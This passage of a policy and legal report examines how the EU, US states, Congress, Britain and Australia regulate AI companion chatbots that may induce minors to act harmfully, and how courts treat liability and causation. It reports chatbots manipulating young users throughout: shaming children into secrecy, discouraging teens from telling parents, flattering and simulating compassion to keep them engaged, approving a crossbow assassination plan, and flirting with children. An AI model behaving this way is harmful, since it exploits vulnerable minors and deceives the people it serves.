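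This favours changing the product over banning it, at least for older teenagers. But many may not want the safer version, since most adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study preferred the more emotional chatbot. Strict conduct rules could backfire in the same way as a ban if most teenagers with that preference would move to a small, unmonitored app, but both policies look better if few would. A survey that followed former Character.AI users would help to show which is more likely.

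The case for barring AI companions is stronger for children of 12 or 13. They reason less well than older teenagers even when calm, and 13-year-olds reported more harmful experiences with chatbots than older teenagers did. They can still practise social skills or write stories with tools built for those purposes. The experts in Neugnot-Cerioli's consultations trusted such tools more than open-ended companionship.

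A ban would also need to define "companion". In Netsafe's survey, 2.6% of respondents had used a companion product, but 30% had asked AI, mostly general chatbots, for personal advice or emotional support. Torney counts ChatGPT as a companion when people use it for emotional support, but a company can't apply that definition at sign-up because it depends on what the user later writes. General chatbots would therefore need rules of conduct even if companion apps were banned. JCOTS similarly advises Virginia's legislators to regulate design features rather than content and to review the effects of any law they pass.

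## What the law forbids and requires

Laws on chatbots rarely address what a chatbot might get a minor to do. Most restrict techniques such as manipulation, restrict content such as encouragement of self-harm, or require features such as break reminders. Whether a law covers a chatbot that talks a 13-year-old into leaving school therefore depends on how the chatbot did it and what harm was likely to follow.

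### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold. Someone must have marketed the system, put it into service or used it. The system must have used one of those techniques. The technique must have been intended to make people take a decision they would not otherwise have made, or have had that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed one. The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

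The Commission reads the ban as also covering a system that manipulates people without any human intending it, for instance because its training data contained many examples of manipulation, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban the same way. On this reading, a persona that began shaming a child into secrecy without anyone intending it could fall under Article 5. But *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a stricter view. The Commission itself wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

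The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. It would have missed most of what companion chatbots do, because a persona that begs a user to stay does so openly.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, among other grounds. A breach also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. The Bundesnetzagentur's example is an AI toy that encourages children to complete risky challenges. Alexa's penny challenge was similar, though a court might not regard one bad search result from a general household device as exploiting a child's age.

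The harm threshold probably excludes most of the milder tasks an AI system might induce a minor to do. Self-harm and violence clearly meet it, but one missed afternoon of school or a small purchase probably doesn't. Secrecy is harder to classify, because most of its harm comes later. An AI agent that honestly offers a teenager €10 for a photograph is not manipulating them, so Article 5(1)(a) would not apply.

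National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone affected can complain to them. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot partly by whether the system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it could cover general chatbots as well as those sold as friends. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is not human and remind the user to take a break every three hours, though sessions shorter than that trigger no reminder.

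In SB 243, the rules on sexual content come closest to regulating what chatbots get minors to do. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from directly telling a known minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The law has no similar rule about stealing, spending money or hiding things from parents. An operator without the required protocol breaks the law regardless of intent. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

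According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry representatives obtained exemptions for smart speakers and video games. A device like the one that suggested the penny challenge could therefore fall outside the law.

It is too early to say whether SB 243 has protected anyone. Operators do not have to begin their annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027. OpenAI introduced break reminders before the law was signed, so they are not evidence that the law worked. Character.AI announced its limits on minors about two weeks after the signing, but the company was also under pressure from lawsuits.

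### Other American laws and bills

Many 2026 state proposals follow SB 243. Ten of those enacted by the end of July have specific provisions for minors, according to JCOTS. Typical proposals require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, a crisis procedure, and safety reports. They also restrict chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals, which could apply to a character like Autism Therapist. The state's attorney general usually enforces them.

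Some proposals limit "manipulative design features" for minors, and their scope depends largely on how they define manipulation. In Washington State's HB 2225, the definition includes encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults, and asking for purchases as a way to maintain the relationship. This fits the milder tasks that an AI system might get a minor to do much more closely than a general ban on harmful content does.

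A Virginia bill would have gone further by barring minors from any companion chatbot *capable* of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or illegal activity. Almost any language model can produce such encouragement in some conversation, so a strict reading would have barred minors from nearly all companion chatbots. Instead of passing the bill, the legislature referred it to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study.

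JCOTS also identifies weaknesses in the enacted laws. Terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, and no technical agency has the power to clarify them. Attorneys general often have few staff for this work. The laws may also face First Amendment challenges on free speech grounds.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. JCOTS describes four bills, one of which had passed the House of Representatives.

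| Bill | Status in August 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Introduced | Bars minors from AI companions; bars chatbots that encourage minors to self-harm, suicide or violence |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Introduced | Requires disclosures, break reminders and policies on drugs, alcohol and gambling for minors |
| KIDS Act | Passed the House | Requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to give minors crisis resources and break reminders |
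| CHATBOT Act | Introduced | Bars advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence; nothing specific to minors |

The GUARD Act comes closest to banning the inducement of a harmful act. As introduced, it applies to companies that know of the danger or recklessly disregard it, so a company could violate it without intending the result. The SAFE BOTs Act could weaken protection in some states, because it would block them from passing their own laws on the same matters. It would also require a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, which could supply some of the evidence that legislators lack.

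A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety protections. That exemption led several states to focus their AI legislation on minors.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services where users share content with one another. Ofcom, the regulator, says this includes sites where users share chatbots they have made, and AI tools that search several websites. A private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside the Act if the chatbot neither lets users share content with one another nor searches several websites. Covered services that children are likely to use must protect them from content that encourages suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or dangerous stunts. These duties do not depend on intent. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever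 is higher.

In February 2026 the British government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on *illegal* content. Intent matters more under these duties, because words count as illegal content only if they amount to an offence, and encouraging suicide is an offence only if it is intentional. For text from a bot, the Act applies this test to the person who may be assumed to control the bot. If that person had no such intent, a persona's encouragement might not count as illegal content.

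In Australia, industry codes that the regulator eSafety registered in September 2025 have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026, separately from the rule on social media accounts. Companies must keep minors from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and must check users' ages if their chatbots can produce such material. Breaches can bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes do not require proof that anyone meant to harm a child. But like the British duties, they focus on dangerous content, so neither probably covers a chatbot that persuades a boy to lie to his parents about where he is going.

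### Whether a reply is a product or speech

Families can sue under older, more general laws. Under *strict product liability*, the maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful and meant no harm. This suits cases in which a chatbot urged something that nobody planned. But Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product. The 1984 ruling cited for this was about whether California could tax programs supplied on punch cards, so it is weak guidance on a chatbot that talks to children.

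Companies, including Google in the Gavalas case, argue that a chatbot's replies are speech. A model has no free speech rights, but JCOTS notes that the First Amendment also protects people's right to listen. If courts fully accepted this argument, they would have to treat a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice somewhat like one over a book.

In the most important ruling so far, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI and Google to proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the characters' output was speech. This was a preliminary decision by one federal trial court, and the settlement in January 2026 prevented a trial or an appeal.

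Under that approach, a family would do better to challenge a design feature than a single sentence the chatbot wrote. Notifications that make a child feel guilty, a memory that stores what the child confides, and the lack of a way to report abuse are all company decisions. The distinction is less clear for sycophancy, which results from training but also appears in what the chatbot writes.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often protects American internet companies from liability for what their users post. That defence is poorly suited to chatbots, because the company's own model writes the replies.

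### Causation when a young person acts

A family that sues for negligence also has to show that the company's conduct caused the harm. In California, the conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned. A death can have several substantial factors, so bullying or depression does not automatically free the company from liability. But conduct is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

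OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on the boy's earlier suicidal thoughts. Such thoughts make causation harder to prove but don't rule it out, because a chatbot can still lead someone to act on an idea they already had, as the petition experiments suggest.

Companies can also argue that the young person's own decision broke the chain of causation. Courts traditionally accepted this argument in cases of suicide and deliberate crime, but they make exceptions, particularly where the act was foreseeable or the defendant had a duty to prevent it. The family's case is stronger when the person is young, because a company can more easily foresee that a 13-year-old will take a persona's words literally.

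A company's knowledge may therefore matter as much as the chat log. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general sent AI companies a warning letter. *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*, from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office, says internal documents showed that Meta had authorised its assistants to flirt with children as young as eight. If a child later acted on such a conversation, Meta would struggle to argue that the flirting was an unforeseeable accident of training.

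The settlements in the Garcia and Texas cases left causation undecided, so each new case still has to argue the question from the beginning.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments can avoid some of these difficulties by suing over deception. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office presents its suit as a case about misleading the public on ChatGPT's safety. A state that proves a safety claim was misleading may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular child's act.

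The states also challenge the chatbot's design. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports allegations that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Few chatbot statutes mention the two tasks that ChatGPT allegedly induces here, disclosing information and keeping secrets. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works.

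The states chose separate suits over one joint case so that each attorney general could use that state's consumer fraud law, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Nebraska's attorney general also wants a local jury to assess the harm to Nebraskans. Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 bills had not received a committee vote.

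OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that the current version is not clearly safer. A court could still penalise earlier conduct, but it would need evidence about the version teenagers now use before ordering changes to the product.

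Other states have tried different legal theories. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, and wants limits on collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging deceptive safety statements and risks to the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance claim concerns harm to the community as a whole, so it doesn't depend on one child's conversation. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* suggests that other states could adapt Kentucky's case against Character.AI to their own consumer and privacy laws.

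Lawsuits by states can change products without a final judgment. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, Fortune reports. But *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, far more than have sued OpenAI. Meta's agreement also doesn't show that the changes will reduce harm.

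### When the minor commits an offence

A child below the age of criminal responsibility cannot be prosecuted, whoever suggested the crime. That age is 10 in England and Wales and 14 in Germany. From that age, persuasion is generally no defence. Duress can be a defence, but usually only if someone threatened the child with death or serious injury. A teenager who stole because an AI persona pleaded with him would not have that defence.

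A chatbot's encouragement can still reduce a minor's punishment. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed by minors, partly because minors are more susceptible to outside pressure than adults. A defence lawyer could use a chat log to show such pressure. It might hurt the case, though, if it shows that the teenager proposed the crime and the chatbot merely approved.

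An English case shows that a chatbot's encouragement may do little to change the verdict. Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a Replika chatbot about his plan, and it had responded with approval. He pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. Chail was an adult with a serious mental illness, so the case is an imperfect guide to how a court would treat a healthy 15-year-old.

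When a human instigates a minor's crime, the instigator can be punished. An adult who asks a teenager to commit a burglary can be guilty of soliciting it or taking part in it. If the child is too young to be responsible, courts can treat the adult as the burglar under a rule called *innocent agency*. A person can also be guilty without wanting the result. Michelle Carter was 17 when she urged her 18-year-old boyfriend to go through with his suicide. A Massachusetts judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 because she had acted recklessly, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict.

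A chatbot that wrote the same messages could not be charged, because it is not a legal person and has no intent or recklessness that criminal law recognises. If an offender gave an AI agent the criminal goal, prosecutors can charge the offender. If nobody did, prosecutors would have to show that the company or someone in it committed a crime, for example by recklessly releasing a product known to encourage violence. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, 2026). A general awareness that chatbots make mistakes may not be enough to prove recklessness.

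The lack of a human instigator can also leave the child worse off. In England and Wales, the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives minors a defence to some offences committed as a direct result of exploitation, though not to the most serious ones, such as murder. A boy whom a gang groomed to carry drugs may be able to use this defence, but a boy who carried them because an AI persona presented the delivery as a mission might not, since he would have difficulty showing that a person had exploited him. Without the defence, he would depend on prosecutors' discretion not to charge him.
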